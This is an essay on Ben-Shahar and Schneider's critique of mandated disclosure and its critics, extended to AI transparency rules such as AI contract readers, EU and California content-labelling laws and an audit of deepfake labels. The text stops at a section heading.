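# Ben-Shahar and Schneider's failure of mandated disclosure, applied to AI transparency rules

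## Why Ben-Shahar and Schneider say mandated disclosure fails

Mandated disclosure legally requires one party to give another standard information to help with a decision. A lender has to state the yearly cost of a loan, a surgeon has to describe the risks of an operation, and a food company has to print the calories on the packet. Legislators have recently applied the technique to artificial intelligence, with laws that require labels on AI-generated content, notices telling people they are talking to a machine, explanations of automated decisions, and published safety reports from the largest developers. The debate over whether mandated disclosure does any good is older than these laws. The broadest attack on mandated disclosure comes from two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan.

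Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) made their case in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, and extended it in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. In a summary of the same title, Ben-Shahar (2014) repeats the book's opening claim that American lawmakers may use mandated disclosure more often than any other way of regulating, and with less success.

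Mortgages illustrate how mandated disclosure is supposed to work. A buyer may sign one or two in a lifetime, while the lender writes them every day. The law therefore requires the lender (the "discloser") to tell the buyer (the "disclosee") the interest rate, fees and penalties in a set form. The buyer can then compare offers and choose sensibly without the state having to fix prices.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the working paper behind the article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) object to a fairly narrow kind of disclosure, the pre-packaged information that a lawmaker thinks lay people need for unfamiliar and complex choices. Their argument largely excludes securities filings, which experts mostly read. They also do not say that information never helps. People often get good at decisions they make repeatedly, and a single plain fact, such as the hygiene grade in a Los Angeles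 restaurant window, can change what customers do.

### A long chain of conditions

On this account a disclosure helps only if three groups of people each do several things right, one after another.

For mandated disclosure to work, lawmakers first have to find a real problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers often start instead from "trouble stories", such as a family losing its house or a research subject dying, and nobody checks how common the case is. Lawmakers also have to judge correctly that disclosure is the right remedy, then decide how much to require and put the requirement into words. If they write a vague standard, such as whatever a reasonable patient would want to know, disclosers have to guess what to include, but to write a precise list, lawmakers have to foresee what every reader will need.

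Disclosers then have to interpret the rule. The working paper uses the example of a doctor who must warn a patient about aspirin, which has more than two dozen possible side effects, including hepatitis, intestinal bleeding and a life-threatening allergic reaction. The doctor has to decide whether to mention the most likely side effects or the most serious ones.

Next, disclosers have to gather the data. The Clery Act, a federal law on campus crime, requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics every year. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. One expert who audits colleges told a reporter that she had never found a campus in full compliance. A college that polices more and encourages students to report crimes also tends to look more dangerous.

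A disclosure can mislead people even when its facts are right. European Union guidelines call a side effect "common" if it occurs in 1–10% of people taking a medicine. Patients in one study took the word to mean around 45%, and doctors around 25%.

Finally, the disclosee must notice the information, read it, understand it and use it. In a study of people who mostly had some college education, 40% could not solve a basic probability problem or turn a percentage into a proportion. Readers who understand the information may still decide on other grounds. Many borrowers seem to consider only whether they can afford the monthly payment, not the disclosed yearly rate. Many people would also rather not decide at all. On a scale of 0 to 100, patients surveyed by researchers rated their desire for medical information at 80 on average and their desire to make the decision themselves at 33.

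A long chain of steps can make a disclosure likely to fail even if each step usually works. Suppose, for illustration, that a disclosure needs six independent steps to go right and each succeeds 70% of the time. All six then succeed only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). For an even chance of overall success, each step would have to work about 89% of the time. With eleven steps (four for lawmakers, three for disclosers and four for disclosees) at 70% each, the chance falls to about 2%.

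This calculation probably overstates the trouble. Success at one step surely makes success at later steps more likely. A legislature that understands a problem is more likely to choose the right facts and word the rule clearly, and a clear rule makes the later steps easier for everyone. Anyone can also make a project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. So the argument depends on evidence about how often particular steps fail.

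### Overload, accumulation and the pull of more disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider return throughout their case to two problems of quantity. The more familiar is the overload effect, in which a single disclosure holds more than its reader can take in. Whalen notes in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure* that an iTunes user faced 15,000 words of disclosure before a 99-cent download. Shortening the text may remove the fact that a given reader needed. Plain language doesn't solve the problem either, because technical words express complex ideas briefly, and a writer who avoids them has to spell everything out. One attempt at a simpler police warning ended up with several rights in a 32-word sentence.

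Ben-Shahar and Schneider present the accumulation problem as their own discovery. Each disclosure competes with all the others for a person's limited attention, so the problem would remain even if every document were excellent. Their working paper follows an imaginary man called Chris, who reads every mandated disclosure he receives, from the warning on his toaster cord to a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice, and falls asleep over his mortgage papers.

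After the financial crisis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, redesigned the main mortgage form and tested it with good results. But that form is one of at least 50 that a borrower receives at closing, easily more than a hundred pages in total, and no single agency has the power to reduce the number. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, which each lawmaker uses without accounting for the others.

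Lawmakers keep adding disclosure mandates because they look cheap and easy. The state spends almost nothing, the cost seems to fall on the party suspected of hiding something, and the two sides are already talking. Disclosure also respects choice, which pleases both those who trust markets and those who care about personal autonomy. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for later rules on consumer credit, by 92 votes to none. Companies would also rather disclose than face stricter rules, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review.

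Disclosure mandates tend to grow, because lawmakers can always imagine someone whom one more fact would have helped. Asking the public what it wants to know gives them no reason to stop. In one large study, 76% of patients wanted to hear about any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. When a disclosure fails, its supporters can conclude that it needed better content. Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain that this makes faith in disclosure close to unfalsifiable.

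### What the studies found

Ben-Shahar and Schneider surveyed existing research across many fields and ran no experiments of their own for the article. They gave no rule for choosing studies, so it is best to judge the evidence field by field.

People rarely read contract terms. PC Pitstop, a software website, hid in its licence agreement a promise of $1,000 to a user who responded. According to the working paper, it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone did. Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge that this is anecdotal. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen provide much better evidence, because they tracked what shoppers did online instead of asking them about their habits. The working paper cites an early version of their study, in which roughly 1 in 1,000 people opened the terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages averaging over 2,000 words,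 which the working paper treats as enough time to read fewer than 150 words. The study published in 2014 had a similar central figure. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) gives it as one or two in every thousand retail software shoppers, based on data from over 90,000 American households.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider regard loans as the fairest test of disclosure, because Congress debated the Truth in Lending Act for eight years and its backers largely got the law they wanted. The act's main device is the annual percentage rate (APR), a single yearly figure for the cost of credit. Borrowers did become more aware of the APR, but 90% of consumers misunderstood how it relates to the interest rate that lenders quote (Ben-Shahar and Schneider 2017). Most also seem to apply the rate to the original sum instead of the shrinking balance. They would therefore expect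 a $1,000 loan at 10%, repaid monthly over a year, to cost $100 in interest, when it actually costs about $55.

There is less evidence on whether borrowers got better deals. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite one study suggesting that interest rates did not measurably improve after a 1988 credit-card disclosure law.

In medicine, disclosure often fails because doctors leave out information. Braddock and colleagues examined conversations between doctors and patients for seven elements of an informed decision, including the alternatives, the risks and benefits, the uncertainties, and a check that the patient had understood. Only 9.0% of decisions met their criteria for completeness. The study offers little evidence about what patients do with full information, since most of them never got it.

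Other studies partly fill that gap. Researchers gave patients far more teaching than a clinic could offer, then immediately asked them simple questions. Patients commonly got a third to a half of them right. In another study, researchers mailed people an explanation of how their health plans paid doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. Their knowledge rose considerably, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions.

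Even the Miranda warning, a short and famous statement that American police must give before questioning a suspect in custody, is often not well understood. The psychologist Richard Rogers reported a test in which detainees paraphrased each part of the warning directly after hearing it. For wording below a sixth-grade reading level, 38.5% showed good comprehension, compared with 20.5% for wording at an eighth- to tenth-grade level. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that between 78% and 96% of suspects waive their rights. The waivers are weaker evidence than the comprehension scores, because a suspect can understand the warning and still choose to talk.

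Scores like these measure how much people miss, but not how the same people would have decided without any disclosure, which a lawmaker considering repeal would want to know.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that nutrition labels are a partial success. Many Americans say the labels changed what they buy, and some market evidence supports this. Before labelling became compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressings advertised their fat content, while makers of fattier dressings did not disclose theirs. The economist Alan Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell once every bottle had to list its fat content.

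Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept the pattern but doubt that disclosure caused it, since tastes and advertising were moving the same way. They also cite research in which people who ate less of one fatty food, such as red meat, made up for it with another, such as dairy products. That objection somewhat shifts the test from whether disclosure improves a choice to whether it improves the whole diet. A shopper who learns which dressing has less fat and buys it has made a better-informed choice, even if they later eat more fat in other foods.

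### Privacy notices

The closest precedent for AI rules is the privacy notice. Like an AI disclosure, it describes a technical process that users can't observe, and it appears on a screen while they are trying to do something else. Many of the companies are also the same. Bambauer and colleagues describe American privacy law as "principally a mandated disclosure regime" in an article excerpted in Public Citizen's *Bambauer et al. Article on Defects in Privacy Disclosures*.

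Lawyers call the underlying model "notice and consent". A company publishes what personal data it collects and how it uses that data. The user reads this, weighs the loss of privacy against the service, and either agrees or goes elsewhere. Agreement counts as permission. In principle, users can also reward companies that ask for less data.

Few people appear to read privacy policies, though there is less direct evidence for this than for contract terms. The working paper cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 1% of internet users even noticed the policies. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a small survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union, who should be among the people most likely to read them. Fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the policies of websites they visited. The team found no field study of privacy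 policies comparable to the one on software licences.

Getting people to read disclosures is only part of the difficulty, because many are hard to understand. According to the working paper, American financial-privacy notices require the reading level of a third- or fourth-year college student. Two-thirds of the privacy forms at academic medical centres require at least some college education.

Most reformers have concluded that the notices should be simpler. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested this idea in a survey experiment. They tried the "best practices" that regulators and interest groups recommend for making notices clear and accessible. They also tried a warning label, which lists only the few practices that consumers would least expect, according to the draft abstract in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy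 Disclosures Doesn't Help*. One outcome they measured, according to an earlier draft quoted in barnoldlaw's *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015), was people's willingness to hand over personal information. The study found that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016).

Overload does not easily explain the warning label's failure, because the label is about as short as a privacy disclosure can be while still telling readers something they didn't know. However, a single survey experiment does not show that every possible design would fail.

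A companion study, Strahilevitz and Kugler's *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (2016), looked at people who did read. It gave large samples of Americans, weighted to match the census, short excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. It randomly assigned them to see either explicit language or vague language, part of which courts had already held too unclear to notify consumers. Many read closely, but the explicit wording made no difference to their responses. If that is right, neither getting people to open the notice nor getting lawyers to write it candidly would be enough.

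Ben-Shahar (2017) presented these findings at a House hearing on algorithms. He testified that simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data, and advised members to look beyond transparency. His claim about companies goes further than his experiment, which measured survey respondents. The legal scholar Richard Craswell's strongest criticism of Ben-Shahar and Schneider also concerns the effect on companies. He distinguishes "static" disclosure, which helps buyers choose among existing products, from "dynamic" disclosure, which pushes sellers to improve them.

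### The harms the authors allege

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that useless disclosures often do harm. For this claim, they rely more on reasoning and examples than on measurement.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider first argue that required information crowds out better information. Doctors and patients have limited time together, and only about half of patients follow their treatment as prescribed. Discussing privacy policies and unlikely side effects leaves less time to explain how to take the medicine. Prominent facts can also mislead. In an example they take from Craswell's earlier work, disclosing the broker's fee led borrowers to overestimate the total cost of a loan.

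They also argue that disclosure helps educated people most, sometimes at other people's expense. Comcast, the American cable company, had a customer agreement that sent disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opted out within 30 days. Customers who found the clause could keep their right to sue, but Comcast's cost of facing those suits went into the price everyone paid.

Both complaints are hard to reconcile with the evidence that few people read disclosures. If one shopper in a thousand opens the terms, the terms can't be taking much attention from the other 999, and the few who benefit can't be costing them much. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is stronger for the doctor, who has to spend the time whether or not the patient listens.

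The remaining harms occur even if nobody reads the disclosures. Much of the cost of disclosure is fixed, so it burdens small firms more than large ones. Some American states make vocational schools report as many as twenty statistics, covering matters such as graduation, exam results and job prospects, and a school with forty students needs much the same record-keeping as one with four thousand. Lawmakers can reduce this burden with a size threshold, as New York City did when it limited its calorie-posting rule to restaurant chains with 15 or more outlets.

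The last harm is that disclosure can weaken other protections, and a threshold does not prevent this. American courts may refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract term, but they usually require some unfairness in how the deal was made, such as the seller hiding the term, as well as in the term itself. A seller who has handed over the required form has hidden nothing. In a 2006 case against the phone company Cingular, a federal court in Washington State rejected a customer's challenge to an arbitration clause because the customer had had unlimited time to read it.

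## The case for keeping or repairing mandated disclosure

Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critics accept that people ignore or misunderstand many of the disclosures they receive, but question whether that makes disclosure a failure. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but complains that they never explain what would count as success. He argues that even if 90% of borrowers misunderstand the APR, a form that helped the other 10% might be worth requiring. This argument has a gap, since some of that 10% may have understood the APR without any form. Craswell also could find no study among those Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite that weighed a disclosure's total costs against its benefits and showed a net loss.

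Craswell uses a study by Cornelia Pechmann to illustrate a fuller accounting of disclosure's effects. UPS had truthfully advertised that it charged less than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of the people who saw the advertisement, 37% wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. Adding a small-print disclaimer cut that share to 29%, but it also cut the share who correctly understood the 10:30 claim from 47% to 33%. Whether the disclaimer helped overall depends on which mistake harms customers more. Sheff (2013), in *Disclosure as Distribution*, adds that any such weighing depends on a judgment about how responsible people are for their own ability to use information.

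### Rules that make sellers improve

Craswell uses a simple model to show that static disclosure, meant to improve buyers' choices, and dynamic disclosure, meant to improve what sellers offer, require different changes in buyers' beliefs. Let s be a product's true safety and r the safety a buyer believes it has. A static disclosure works if it moves r closer to s, while a dynamic disclosure works if it makes r change by the same amount as s when a seller changes s, which Craswell writes as ∂r/∂s = 1.

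Suppose every router on the market scores 60 out of 100 for safety and buyers correctly believe this, so static disclosure would correct no mistaken beliefs. Now one maker raises its score to 80, but buyers raise their estimate only to 65. Because buyers recognize only five of the 20 points (∂r/∂s = 0.25), the maker has little reason to improve. A disclosure that showed buyers the whole improvement would restore the incentive, even if they didn't know how safety was measured. Few drivers could explain how the US government tests fuel economy, but they can still compare cars by miles per gallon.

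The two goals can also conflict. A warning on every food packet that high sodium is dangerous might correct people's general beliefs about sodium but make them less alert to differences between brands.

Cigarettes provide some of Craswell's best evidence. From the early 1950s to the mid-1960s, American smokers repeatedly gained and lost access to tar and nicotine figures, as magazines printed them, advertisers featured them and regulators restricted their use. Average levels typically fell while the figures were available and stopped falling when they weren't. Public worry about smoking grew fairly steadily, so it can't easily explain why the declines stopped and resumed. The figures may still have misled smokers about the danger of low-tar brands, which was the official reason for restricting them.

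Timing also counts against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's suspicion that changing tastes explain the drop in sales of fatty salad dressings. The fattiest dressings were already slowly losing market share, but the steep fall began in 1994, when the labelling rules took effect. Craswell calls this a dynamic success, though by his own definitions it looks at least partly static, because shoppers could have produced the whole change by switching between existing dressings.

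Craswell also thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider miss something by setting aside voluntary disclosure. Once the government sets a standard way to measure fuel economy or tar, sellers with good figures often pay to advertise them. No cigarette company paid to advertise the Surgeon General's warning, which was the same on every packet. Lawmakers who want a dynamic effect should therefore require disclosure of facts that differ between competitors.

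Even then, sellers may not want a good score. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, considered making lenders disclose how harsh their contract terms were for borrowers who fell behind on payments. It concluded that a lender known for leniency would attract borrowers who expected to default, and banned the worst practices instead.

The economist Ginger Jin argued in a 2015 essay for The Regulatory Review that sellers sometimes improve even when buyers do nothing, whereas in Craswell's model they improve because buyers notice. After Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the poorly rated centres, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. When the law made water utilities disclose contaminant levels, large utilities cut their total violations by 30–44% and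 their more severe health violations by 40–57%, even though their customers could hardly switch to another water supply. Jin thinks fear of looking bad in public can be enough to make sellers improve, and that a firm that has to measure a problem can no longer claim ignorance of it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied two days later in *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review. They said they had never claimed that every disclosure fails, only that many major failures far outweigh a few modest successes. They also said their book does not cover reports that help the government regulate, such as emissions data sent to the Environmental Protection Agency. This narrows their claim considerably, so a law meant mainly to put pressure on companies could succeed without contradicting it.

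### Other readers, and firms that read themselves

Some defenders argue that disclosure can work through information intermediaries, meaning the journalists, researchers, rating bodies, litigants and software tools that read disclosures on other people's behalf. IAPP's *Protect consumer privacy* makes this point about financial privacy notices, which regulators, consumer groups and reporters read even though consumers don't.

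Ben-Shahar answers that reliable intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't depend on it. That is plausible for restaurant reviews, since a reviewer can eat the food, but less so for facts that only the seller holds. Lauren Willis, a law professor who shares much of the critics' pessimism, points out in The Regulatory Review that drug companies sometimes hide unfavourable trial results and some businesses pay for their own online reviews. An intermediary that relies on what firms volunteer can pass on their distortions.

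Writing a disclosure may also make a firm examine its own practices. Swire (2004), in *Comment on Interagency Proposal to Consider Alternative Forms of Privacy Notices*, defends the notices that a 1999 financial privacy law required American banks to send, which critics had mocked as legalistic and expensive. He argues that having to publish a policy and then obey it forced banks into "considerable self-scrutiny" about how they handled data and reduced the risk of egregious practices. Swire was the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser when Congress passed the law, so he knew the process well but was not a neutral observer.

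Some of Swire's own evidence shows how little a truthful notice can achieve. The 1999 law let customers refuse some sharing of their data with outside companies, but exempted financial firms that marketed products jointly. In 2000 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, examined 100 online financial institutions. Forty-four said they did not share data with outside parties as the law defined them, yet 30 of the 44 reserved the right to share it with joint marketing partners. This intermediary had read the notices and found the loophole, but Swire was still urging Congress to close it in 2002. IAPP's article is much harsher on the law than Swire is, concluding that it does almost nothing for consumers' privacy.

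### Hospital report cards

There is also evidence that disclosure can make sellers behave worse, which weakens the argument that it improves them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count report cards on doctors and hospitals among disclosure's failures, and the best-known case is heart bypass surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for the operation. It added each surgeon's rate in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year.

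The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons can see risks that a database doesn't record, so they can easily improve their scores by turning away the patients most likely to die. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

Earlier studies of New York had found that deaths among bypass patients fell. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that the mix of patients had changed. They looked at elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons had little influence over who entered this group because a heart attack is an emergency. They then compared the change in the two report-card states with the change elsewhere.

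Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, who gained little from it. Sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital during the previous year, did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in the other. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, they found the same fall in deaths that had encouraged earlier researchers.

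The report cards did some good. Patients with more severe illness increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which is desirable if those hospitals treat them better. But overall the policy raised costs and harmed patients, at least over the few years the data covered. Dranove and colleagues note that the long-run effect could be positive.

These results fit Craswell's framework better than they fit the claim that disclosure does nothing. The report cards changed what surgeons did, but gave them a way to score well without operating better. Jin argues that gaming shows a disclosure affects behavior, and that the remedy is better measurement. The paper by Dranove and colleagues gives her limited support. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, not by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figures by refusing to operate. The paper found no robust sign of a similar shift in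 surgery there, and heart failure among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. California's scheme started only in the last year of the data, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Warnings that work without informing

Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of the critique but thinks it covers only one way that disclosure can work. A stack of mortgage documents calls for slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often call "System 2", and Ben-Shahar and Schneider show that people seldom do the work it demands. Disclosure can also work through fast, automatic thinking ("System 1"), by making one fact hard to ignore or attaching an unpleasant feeling to a product, and neither requires much reading.

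Calorie counts on menus may work this way. One study found that posting them at Starbucks reduced average calories per transaction by 6%. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not improve by a statistically significant amount, but significantly more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they described what mattered in their choice. In Canada, cigarette packets have carried graphic warnings since 2000. A study that compared the change in smoking rates there with the change elsewhere estimated that the warnings cut the share of people who smoke by 12.1–19.6%.

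In their reply, Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that people who order slightly less from a calorie-labelled menu are still hungry and eat more between meals. The Starbucks results weaken this objection a little, since customers who had seen the calorie counts also bought fewer calories at branches that didn't post them. But sales records don't show what those customers ate at home.

Bubb's own objection is that such a disclosure steers people instead of informing them. Some scholars defend frightening pictures on cigarette packets because they correct smokers who underestimate the risk. Bubb checked this against a survey that asked smokers how many in 100 smokers would die from a smoking-related illness. The right answer is about 50, and only 41.5% of smokers guessed too low. A picture that raises every smoker's estimate would therefore move most smokers further from the truth or leave them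 no better informed. Governments can still justify the pictures as a way to reduce smoking, but then they are deciding what people ought to do.

Officials need to be confident about that decision, and when they are, Bubb thinks a ban or product standard will often work better. The effects of a fuel-economy standard are fairly easy to predict, but the Environmental Protection Agency redesigned its fuel-economy labels without a field test and admitted it might not know their effect until they were in use. The case for warnings is stronger where a ban would be impractical, as with alcohol during Prohibition.

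Ben-Shahar and Schneider want a presumption against mandated disclosure. Bubb wants no presumption either way, and would have regulators test each disclosure, compare it with the alternatives and keep it only if the benefits justified the costs. He expects this would lead to the repeal of many existing rules. They also draw different lessons from restaurant hygiene grades. One study found that the grades reduced food-borne illness by 20% in Los Angeles, while a later study found no health benefit in San Diego or New York. Ben-Shahar and Schneider take this as evidence that simple grades are hard to get right. Bubb asks what Los Angeles did differently, and notes that nearly every San Diego restaurant got an A, while a New York restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its later scores.

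The accumulation problem is the best answer to Bubb, because every form at a mortgage closing could pass a test on its own and still go unread in the stack. Field trials would help by showing whether borrowers use a new form when they receive it with all the others. But the trials would miss much of the form's downside unless researchers also measured how much less attention borrowers gave to everything else.

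### What firms do without a mandate

In *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, Radin (2014) asks why Ben-Shahar and Schneider attack only disclosure that the law requires. Many mandates are a response to what firms do when they can write whatever fine print they like. Customers don't read or understand this fine print either, and firms take advantage of that. Repealing the mandates would leave the fine print in place.

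Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies and business ethics, argues in *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, that much of Apple's iTunes text is legal self-protection written by private lawyers. The same is true of many software licences, which supply the best data on how rarely people read. Those data are good evidence that people rarely read such text, but weaker evidence that disclosure mandates are to blame for it.

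Willis argues that fine print gets so long because a firm that makes thousands of sales finds it worthwhile to draft every clause with care, while its customers make too many different purchases to study the terms. Each clause seems unlikely to matter, but the losses add up over a lifetime of contracts. She blames the law for letting firms bind customers to terms they would never expect. Ben-Shahar and Schneider partly agree, writing near the end of their book that disclosure alone "should not have legal consequences". If courts adopted that rule, companies like Cingular could no longer defend a harsh term by showing that the customer had time to read it.

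Firms may not reveal useful facts unless they are forced to, because buyers seem less suspicious of silence than economic theory assumes. In theory, buyers treat silence as a bad sign, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. But Bubb cites evidence that audiences overestimate the quality of films that studios withhold from critics before release. Jin describes a scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, that let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Only 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and 48% of the restaurants that stayed silent had received an A. If diners had treated silence as a warning, the restaurants with an A would have had good reason to post it.

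When asked what should replace mandated disclosure, Ben-Shahar replies that little is lost by abandoning something that doesn't work, and that lawmakers should then ask which problems need regulation at all and what might solve them. This leaves Radin's question about the people stuck with bad terms largely unanswered. But Radin's argument is also limited, because the harm done by private fine print doesn't show that a mandated notice reduces it. Her argument supports banning the worst terms at least as strongly as it supports mandated notice, and Willis would take roughly that approach.

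### Tailored disclosure and software that reads

Newer proposals would keep the information but change who receives it or what reads it. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz (2014) suggested using data about individuals to choose what each person sees. Christoph Busch (2019) developed the idea for consumer and privacy law in *Implementing Personalized Law*. Ben-Shahar himself later explored tailored rules, including disclosures, with Porat in *Personalized Law* (2021).

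In personalized disclosure, software uses data about a person, such as age, health or past purchases, to predict which facts are relevant to that person's decision. The discloser then shows only those facts. A man buying a medicine wouldn't have to read about its risks in pregnancy. In principle, the method could also deal with the case of Bubb's smokers by showing a frightening picture only to those who underestimate the danger.

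Tailoring shortens each document, which reduces overload and accumulation, but somebody has to hold the personal data and decide what to leave out. A seller in that role could hide an awkward fact by predicting that the buyer won't care. Craswell's dynamic effect also came from sellers competing on a common score, which they may no longer have if every buyer sees different facts.

With AI-mediated disclosure, the company publishes the full text and an AI system reads it for the user. Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher (2022), in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, describe systems that simplify legal language, adapt it to the reader, interpret specific terms and rank contracts by quality. A user could ask whether a subscription renews automatically and get an answer without opening the contract. A more capable assistant could compare several companies' terms, warn the user about an unusual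 term, or cancel the subscription itself.

Noam Kolt (2022) tested an early version of this idea in *Predicting Consumer Contracts*. He asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, questions about the terms of service of popular American websites. It did poorly on some questions about terms that favoured consumers. Its answers also depended heavily on how he worded the questions but surprisingly little on changes to the contract's wording, which suggests that it wasn't always relying on the text. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are more useful for identifying errors to test for than for estimating current accuracy.

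Software most clearly fixes the reading step in the chain of conditions that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. It can read all 50 mortgage forms, so it also eases the accumulation problem, as long as it doesn't interrupt the user with 50 warnings. It can also help with comprehension by answering follow-up questions, which a printed notice can't do.

Software can't fix a disclosure that is vague or false. Swire quotes a privacy policy for a store credit card that promised to "carefully select" the financial firms receiving customers' data. He thought a breach of that promise would be very hard to prove. A software assistant could point out that the wording commits the bank to almost nothing, but it couldn't find out where the data went. A better explanation also doesn't help people who have no alternative, such as customers of a water utility.

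The assistant creates new problems. It may misread a term, and a user who relies on it is unlikely to notice. Its supplier may earn money from the sellers the assistant is supposed to judge, or may have written the privacy policy the user is asking about. To know what matters to the user, the assistant also needs much of the personal information that a careful user would want to protect.

Even an accurate and loyal assistant may not change what people choose, just as explicit wording failed to sway the careful readers in Strahilevitz and Kugler's experiment. An assistant might therefore help most by acting for them. Swire observes that most customers stay with the default a company or law sets. When American states let drivers opt out of having their licence details used for marketing, from the low single digits to about 20% of drivers did so. An assistant could opt out for everyone who had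 told it once that they wanted privacy. Companies that offer an opt-out because few people use it might then withdraw it, unless the law required them to keep it.

If assistants also steered enough purchases towards better terms, sellers would have a reason to improve their terms even if no customer read them. But sellers would also have a reason to write terms that the software scores highly and that still favour the seller, much as New York's surgeons found they could raise their scores by choosing healthier patients.

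## Whether labels, chatbot notices and explanations help the people who receive them

AI rules give individuals three main kinds of disclosure: labels on content, chatbot notices and explanations of automated decisions.

### What the labelling laws require

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a generative AI system must put a machine-readable mark in its output, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake, meaning images, audio or video that could pass as authentic, must visibly disclose that AI was involved. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. EU lawmakers did not change the substance of these duties when they postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

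The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, along with an optional EU icon. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

The Act exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons, an exemption that could cover much of what appears on social media. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, but does not directly require them to do this.

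California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duties, and legislators amended it within two months. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the original version required large providers to embed a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment of 30 September dropped the visible label option and extended the law to smaller providers. Providers must still embed the hidden mark and offer a free tool that detects it, while AI-written text remains exempt.

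State senator Josh Becker, who co-authored the law, compared the hidden mark to a "nutrition list" in Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). Unlike a nutrition list, which shoppers can read on the packet, the mark doesn't help viewers until software finds it and shows them the result. California will require large platforms to do this from January 2027. A companion law, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, will also forbid them from knowingly removing the marks.

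### How many labels reach the viewer

Many deepfakes still circulate without a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 for words linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump". In a random sample of 400 of the resulting posts, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. Labels were much more common on posts found through search terms such as "aigenerated", where the caption often already gave viewers a clue.

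The researchers also made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them from an empty account. Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads within a day. The share ranged from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X. Fifteen of the 17 files contained marks that freely available tools could detect, so the platforms, not the AI companies, were responsible for most of the missing labels. Only 60% of Instagram's labels appeared directly on the post, and users had to open the description to find the rest.

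Label coverage seems to be improving. Most earlier audits found labels on at most half of AI content, usually added by the creators, though the audits used different methods. Labels can also tell viewers something they could not work out for themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied five posts with platform labels at length and found no clear signs of AI. If the labels were right, ordinary viewers had little chance of spotting the AI content unaided.

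### What people do with a label

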